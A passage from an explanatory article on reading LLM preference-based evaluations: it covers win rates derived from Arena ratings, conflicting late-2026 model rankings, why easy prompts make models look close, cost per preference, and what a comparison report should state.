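*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that ratings determine win rates. Its method first predicts, for each prompt and pair of models, how likely people are to prefer each answer. It can use any predictor, including a model judge, and then corrects the predictions using real votes. For example, if a judge predicts that W will win 60% of some group of battles and W wins 54% of the real votes, the method lowers the estimate by about six points. The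 paper tests the method on synthetic and real preference data.

An evaluator using this method must still choose which score to calculate, and the choice can change the winner. Suppose Z wins 55% of the time on nine prompts out of ten, and W wins 95% of the time on the tenth. W's average win rate is 50%. But if the evaluator converts each prompt's win rate into rating points before averaging, W leads by 20 points because its advantage on the tenth prompt is so large. Frauen and colleagues accept that no ranking method is best by every criterion. The average win rate seems the natural choice for someone who wants to know how often a model will give them the better answer.

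### The November 2026 rankings

In the week ending 22 November 2026, Arena's text ranking put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 ± 10 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1,503 ± 9, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The 24-point gap is probably not due to chance, since the margin on the difference is about ±13. With that gap, Carbon would be expected to win 53 out of 100 comparisons with Fable.

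Fable 5.2 did better than Carbon in other evaluations that month, including one of Arena's own. On Arena's ranking for front-end development (building the part of a website that users see), Fable 5.2 led with 1,824 and Carbon was fourth with 1,769, a gap that corresponds to 58 wins out of 100 for Fable 5.2. Both lists use anonymous votes on the same platform, so the difference in tasks probably explains most of the reversal. The configurations differed slightly, though, because Fable 5.2 ran at "max" effort on the text list and "xhigh" on the front-end list.

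Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index. Most tests of this kind score a model on whether it gets set tasks right, not on whether people prefer its answers. The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon took the lead on 28 October with a score of 59. Carbon came first in only four of the nine evaluations, and its strengths were reasoning, knowledge and science, not coding or office work. By 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

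The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. It also reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for employees, which a win rate could not have shown.

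These results are compatible because they measure different things. Arena's text votes measure which answers people like on whatever they happen to ask, and many of those requests are easy for any leading model. Front-end votes, set tests and graded work involve longer or harder jobs. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) likewise finds Fable 5.2 no better in his own use than Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. On Arena's text list, Opus 5.5 had 1,506 points and Fable 5.2 had 1,503.

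Evaluations of professional work don't all agree either. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first but calls it bad at software engineering. Epoch's tasks come from a single research group, and in October there were only eleven of them (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). With eleven tasks, changing one result from complete failure to complete success raises the average by nine points. Epoch's 17-point gap is good evidence about work like Epoch's tasks, but weaker evidence about law or chip design.

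Even one evaluator's overall score can hide opposite strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by subject. The earlier GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. This is the same problem as with W and Z, and voting does not cause it.

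None of these evaluations establishes that either Carbon or Fable 5.2 is the best model. A reader choosing between them should start with the evaluation whose tasks are most like their own.

### Why easy prompts make small models look close

On an easy prompt, a small model and a large one both give a good answer, and the vote depends on taste. Suppose W succeeds on a prompt with probability *a* and Y with probability *b*, independently. If only one succeeds, it wins. If both succeed or both fail, the judge in effect tosses a coin. Then

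W's win rate = 50% + (a − b)/2

| Prompts | W succeeds | Y succeeds | W's win rate | W's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 95% | 52% | 14 points |
| Demanding | 60% | 20% | 70% | 147 points |
| Nearly impossible | 5% | 1% | 52% | 14 points |

In the first row, Y fails five times as often as W, but the models look almost equal. That difference in failure rates may be acceptable for film recommendations and unacceptable for drug doses. Very hard prompts also make the models look similar, because both usually fail. Comparisons between models of different sizes are therefore most informative on prompts that the large model can usually handle and the small one usually can't.

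Arena's lists contain a similar pattern. Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 had text ratings of 1,504, 1,503 and 1,503, so the two newer versions showed no gain on text. But a week earlier, IT之家's summary put Fable 5.2 96 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on front-end development, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 63%. Anthropic may have worked more on code than on conversation. Text prompts still separate some of the best models, since Carbon was at least 23 points ahead of all three.

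### What a 45% win rate at a tenth of the price supports

Suppose a company tests W and Y on its own customers' questions, most of which are easy. Y wins 45% of the battles, counting each tie as half a win, and costs 1 cent per answer, compared with 10 cents for W.

This win rate means that for every 100 questions, the judges preferred W's answer about 10 more times than they preferred Y's. It does not mean that Y is 45% or 90% as good as W. W costs an extra 9 cents per question, or $9 per 100 questions, so each of those 10 extra preferences costs 90 cents. The company can ask whether a better-liked answer is worth that much, which it probably isn't for many customer-service questions.

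Real pairs can be even closer. In the week to 15 November, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a text rating of 1,497 and Claude Fable 5 had 1,504, so Gemini 3.8 Flash had an expected win rate of 49% against Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5 cost over 13 times as much per token.

The 45% figure doesn't show how badly Y loses. Y might be slightly less pleasing than W on every question, or it might match W on 90% of questions and fail completely on the other 10% (0.9 × 50% = 45%).

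In the second case, the company could send every question to Y first and pass only the failures on to W. That would cost an average of 2 cents per question (1 cent for Y, plus 10 cents for W on a tenth of the questions), and customers would like the answers about as much as W's. This works only if there is a way to detect the failures, such as a program that runs the code or a customer who complains. If nobody notices the failures and each one costs the company a dollar, they cost an average of 10 cents per question, more than the 9 cents saved by using Y instead of W.

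So the company should read a sample of Y's losses before it decides. A judge that gives scores can help find the worst ones. Kargi and Salinas found that their judges' scores for two strong models typically differed by about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 for a strong model and a weak one, so a loss by four or five points would stand out.

### How far behind an open-weight model is

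Z's 50-point deficit means that W wins 57 battles out of 100 on the platform's mix of prompts. Someone who wants to run a model privately may accept that without much thought. But the size of the deficit depends on the task. Three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max, trailed Gemini 4 Carbon by 39 to 45 points on Arena's text list in late November. On front-end development they trailed it by 86 to 110. (IT之家 groups models by country, so a reader still has to check the licence of each one before treating its gap as an open-weight gap.)

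People often prefer to express the distance in time. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. An evaluator can make a rough conversion from ratings:

months behind = rating gap / points the leaders gain per month

Z is five months behind W if the leading models gain 10 points a month, and ten months behind if they gain 5. This conversion is unreliable when the leaders' ratings hardly move, as with the three versions of Claude Fable on the text list. A few points could then make an open model seem years behind or let it catch up suddenly. It is safer to name an older closed model that Z matches on the relevant task and give that model's release date.

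Z's rating also applies only to the host and numerical precision used in the test. The gap may be larger for a buyer who runs a compressed copy on a laptop, and smaller for one who trains Z further on their own documents.

### What a report of a comparison should state

Readers can use a win rate only if they know which systems, prompts and judges produced it. The table lists what a report should state, with example entries for an invented test of W, X, Y and Z.

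| What to state | Entry for the four models |
|---|---|
| Configurations | Version, host, effort, system prompt, tools, sampling settings and dates for each model, plus the precision for Z |
| Matching rule | Each model at its default settings |
| Prompts | Taken from users' own work; 57% coding, 43% writing |
| Judges | 1,500 professional programmers and editors, who saw no model names |
| Battles | 2,000 votes on each of the six pairs, none inferred from other pairs |
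| Ties and adjustments | Ties count half; no adjustment for style |
| Overall results | W beat X 51.4%, Z 57.1% and Y 64.0% of the time, each ±2.2 points |
| Results by task | W beat Z on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts |
| Price and time | W took 40 seconds and cost 10 cents per answer, Y took 5 seconds and cost 1 cent, with the same figures for X and Z and the date of the price list |
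| Correctness | Share of each model's code that passed tests, and of its factual claims that survived a check |
| Developers' influence | Number of private variants each developer tested, and any payments to the evaluator |

The price entry should also mention discounts. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at half price with no confirmed end date, and Artificial Analysis used the standard price in its charts, so two accurate reports could have given prices that differed by a factor of two.

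These entries support a different conclusion about each pair. W and X are too close to separate with 2,000 votes, so a buyer can choose between them on price or habit. Between W and Z, a software team has good reason to choose W, and a publisher to choose Z. W gains 28 net preferences over Y per 100 questions for an extra $9, or about 32 cents each. Whether that is a good price depends on the buyer's work and on how many of Y's losing answers were unusable.
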